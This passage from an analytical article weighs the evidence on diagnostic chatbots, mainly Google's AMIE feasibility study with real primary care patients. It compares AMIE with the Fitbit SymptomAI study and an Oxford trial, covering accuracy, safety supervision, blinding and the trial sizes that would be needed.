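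Breda and colleagues reply that the agent also did better in the conversations that clinicians rated as most complete, so they think the restriction had only a subtle effect. This is reasonable but can't settle the question, because doctors who lead an interview may ask follow-up questions that nobody reading the transcript would notice were missing. A fair comparison would have doctors interview some of the patients themselves.

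### AMIE moves from actors to a clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research chatbot for medical consultations. In its first major study, published as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in 2025, it diagnosed patients played by trained actors more accurately than primary care doctors did. However, the doctors had to use text chat, which is not how they usually work. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes a later version that holds video consultations, again in simulated settings.

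*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of AMIE with real patients. *The Lancet* published a version of the study in October 2026. The test ran between April and November 2025 at a teaching hospital's primary care practice in Boston. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood so that they could correct it, and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 then saw their doctor.

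These patients were easier to help than many users of a public chatbot would be. Clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Participants had to have a single main complaint, English as their primary language and a laptop or desktop computer. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

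### What does "no safety stops" mean?

A physician watched every chat through screen sharing and had to stop it if the patient was at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it. This never happened. If the true rate of such stops is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 100 chats is

$$(1-p)^{100}$$

which is still 5% when $p$ is 3%. So the result is compatible with about three stops in every 100 chats, even among patients selected in this way.

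The supervising physicians sometimes corrected AMIE or added to what it had told patients. The preprint lists three cases. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in another the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had said that the date of a past operation was in the future. The count is higher for the published version, for which Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one hallucination and five conversations in which clinical information was added.

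None of these cases counted as a safety stop, partly because the physician could wait and speak to the patient afterwards. When someone uses a chatbot alone at home, nobody else is there to ask about an emergency if the chatbot doesn't. Nobody in the study was sent to emergency care, so it also couldn't test whether AMIE recognises emergencies, the task in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged some patients.

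Brodeur and colleagues point out that patients knew someone was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. They might have been less likely to argue with the chatbot or to quote something they had read online.

### How often was AMIE right?

Eight weeks after the appointment, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions read each patient's medical record, including any later test results, and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first in 55 of 98 cases (56%), in its top three in 73 (about 75%) and in its top seven in 88 (90%). With 98 patients, the margin of error for the 56% is about 10 percentage points.

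This is a better reference than a participant's memory, but it isn't fully independent of AMIE. The reviewers hadn't seen AMIE's list, but no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. For those patients, the reviewers relied mostly on the recorded judgement of a doctor who may have read the list before the appointment.

AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed. This could be because AMIE influenced the doctors, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and illnesses that need no test may be easier to recognise. Accuracy was still high in the confirmed cases, so influence on the doctors can't explain most of AMIE's accuracy.

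Brodeur and colleagues tracked the probability AMIE gave each diagnosis during the chat and found that neither its confidence nor its entropy was associated with accuracy. Its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not the final list was correct. A stopping rule based on entropy would therefore not have distinguished interviews that led to a correct list from those that didn't.

The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors. Other physicians rated both without knowing which was which, and found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The study had fewer than 100 patients, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show the two were equally good.

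The raters were not told who had written each plan, but this blinding only partly worked. They guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases). The comparison was also uneven in both directions. The doctors could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had no examination findings or medical record. But AMIE tended to give longer lists, and the researchers removed some of its suggestions to match the length of the doctors' lists.

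### Why do the three studies differ so much?

| | Oxford trial | SymptomAI | AMIE in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Acted out from a scenario | Real | Real, after screening |
| Who led the conversation | Mostly the participant | The user in one version, the agent in four | AMIE |
| Model | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, later 2.5 Flash |
| Correct answer | Any condition on the doctors' list | The diagnosis the user reported | The diagnosis in the medical record |
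| Whose answer counted | The participant's | The agent's first five | AMIE's first seven |
| Result | 34.5% or less | 77.7% | 90% |

The most important difference is that the Oxford figure measures what people wrote down after the conversation, whereas the Google figures measure what the chatbot suggested. The closest Oxford equivalent is the share of conversations in which the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, which was 66 to 73%, not far below SymptomAI's 77.7%. These figures still aren't strictly comparable, because the Oxford chatbots suggested only about two conditions on average, but any of several acceptable conditions counted as correct.

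Neither Google study measured whether users could identify the right diagnosis from the list. Fitbit users might have had as much trouble with five suggestions as the Oxford participants had with two. AMIE's patients had less need to choose, since they spoke to one physician straight after the chat and another at the appointment.

The number of diagnoses a system lists also matters. AMIE's result would be 56% instead of 90% if only its first suggestion counted. A patient who reads seven possible diagnoses, one of them correct, may not know much more than before.

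Who leads the conversation is the best-supported of these explanations, because Breda and colleagues assigned the versions at random. It also fits the Oxford conversations, in which the chatbots often answered without asking for missing details. The effects of a newer model and a real illness are harder to separate. Google tested newer models than Oxford did, and its users described their own symptoms, so either difference could have raised the scores. Repeating the Oxford trial with a current model that questions people before advising them would show how much of the problem remains.

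### What did people do afterwards?

An accurate diagnosis helps only if it leads to better decisions, and these studies provide little evidence on whether it does. Participants in the Oxford study chose a level of care for an imaginary illness. Breda and colleagues asked Fitbit users whether a doctor had given them a diagnosis, but their accuracy results don't show whether the chat led anyone to seek or avoid care.

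The AMIE study comes closest to testing whether a chat with a symptom checker persuades patients not to see a doctor. Of the 100 patients who finished the chat, two missed their appointment. One no longer had symptoms, and the other was outside Massachusetts, where the law didn't allow the planned video visit. Both saw their doctor later, and their records showed no harm from the delay. So there is no sign that the chat persuaded patients to stay away, though volunteers for such a study may be unusually keen to see a doctor.

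Doctors completed a questionnaire for 60 of the visits. In 16 of these, they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75% of the time and said it had definitely or probably changed what they did 57% of the time. The questionnaire didn't establish whether those changes were improvements. One doctor rated a chat "somewhat harmful" because, according to Hits Radio, AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

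Google announced the results in a post by Schaekermann (2026) titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The evidence for this comes mainly from interviews, in which doctors said they could build rapport faster and that patients arrived better prepared. But the interviews covered only the ten doctors who had seen the most patients in the study. The study also had no comparison group, as Live Well News notes in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), so nobody knows how the same appointments would have gone without AMIE. The researchers are more cautious in the published paper, writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

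Brodeur and colleagues cite a study in which talking to a language model before seeing a specialist made patients' consultations more efficient and their care seem better coordinated. They also cite a test of Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health, on a medical advice line. The test found Mo generally safe, but a physician had to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. Both studies tested chatbots working alongside doctors, which is not how most people use ChatGPT.

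The evidence is more indirect for people who look up their symptoms alone. Breda and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a rise in online searches for a symptom predicted fewer outpatient visits for the same problem. If chatbots have a similar effect, they could spare people unnecessary appointments or keep away some who need one, and a count of visits can't distinguish between the two.

A trial that could distinguish between them would have to be large. Suppose that people miss 20% of their emergencies without a chatbot and 10% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need about 200 emergencies in each group:

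$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times0.8+0.1\times0.9)}{(0.2-0.1)^2}\approx 196$$

If 2% of users have an emergency, the trial would need about 10,000 users in each group. A company with a popular app could recruit that many, since the Fitbit study enrolled 40,000 people. But the trial would also have to find out what happened to almost all of its users, including those who never saw a doctor. The Fitbit study obtained a diagnosis for only 1,228 people.
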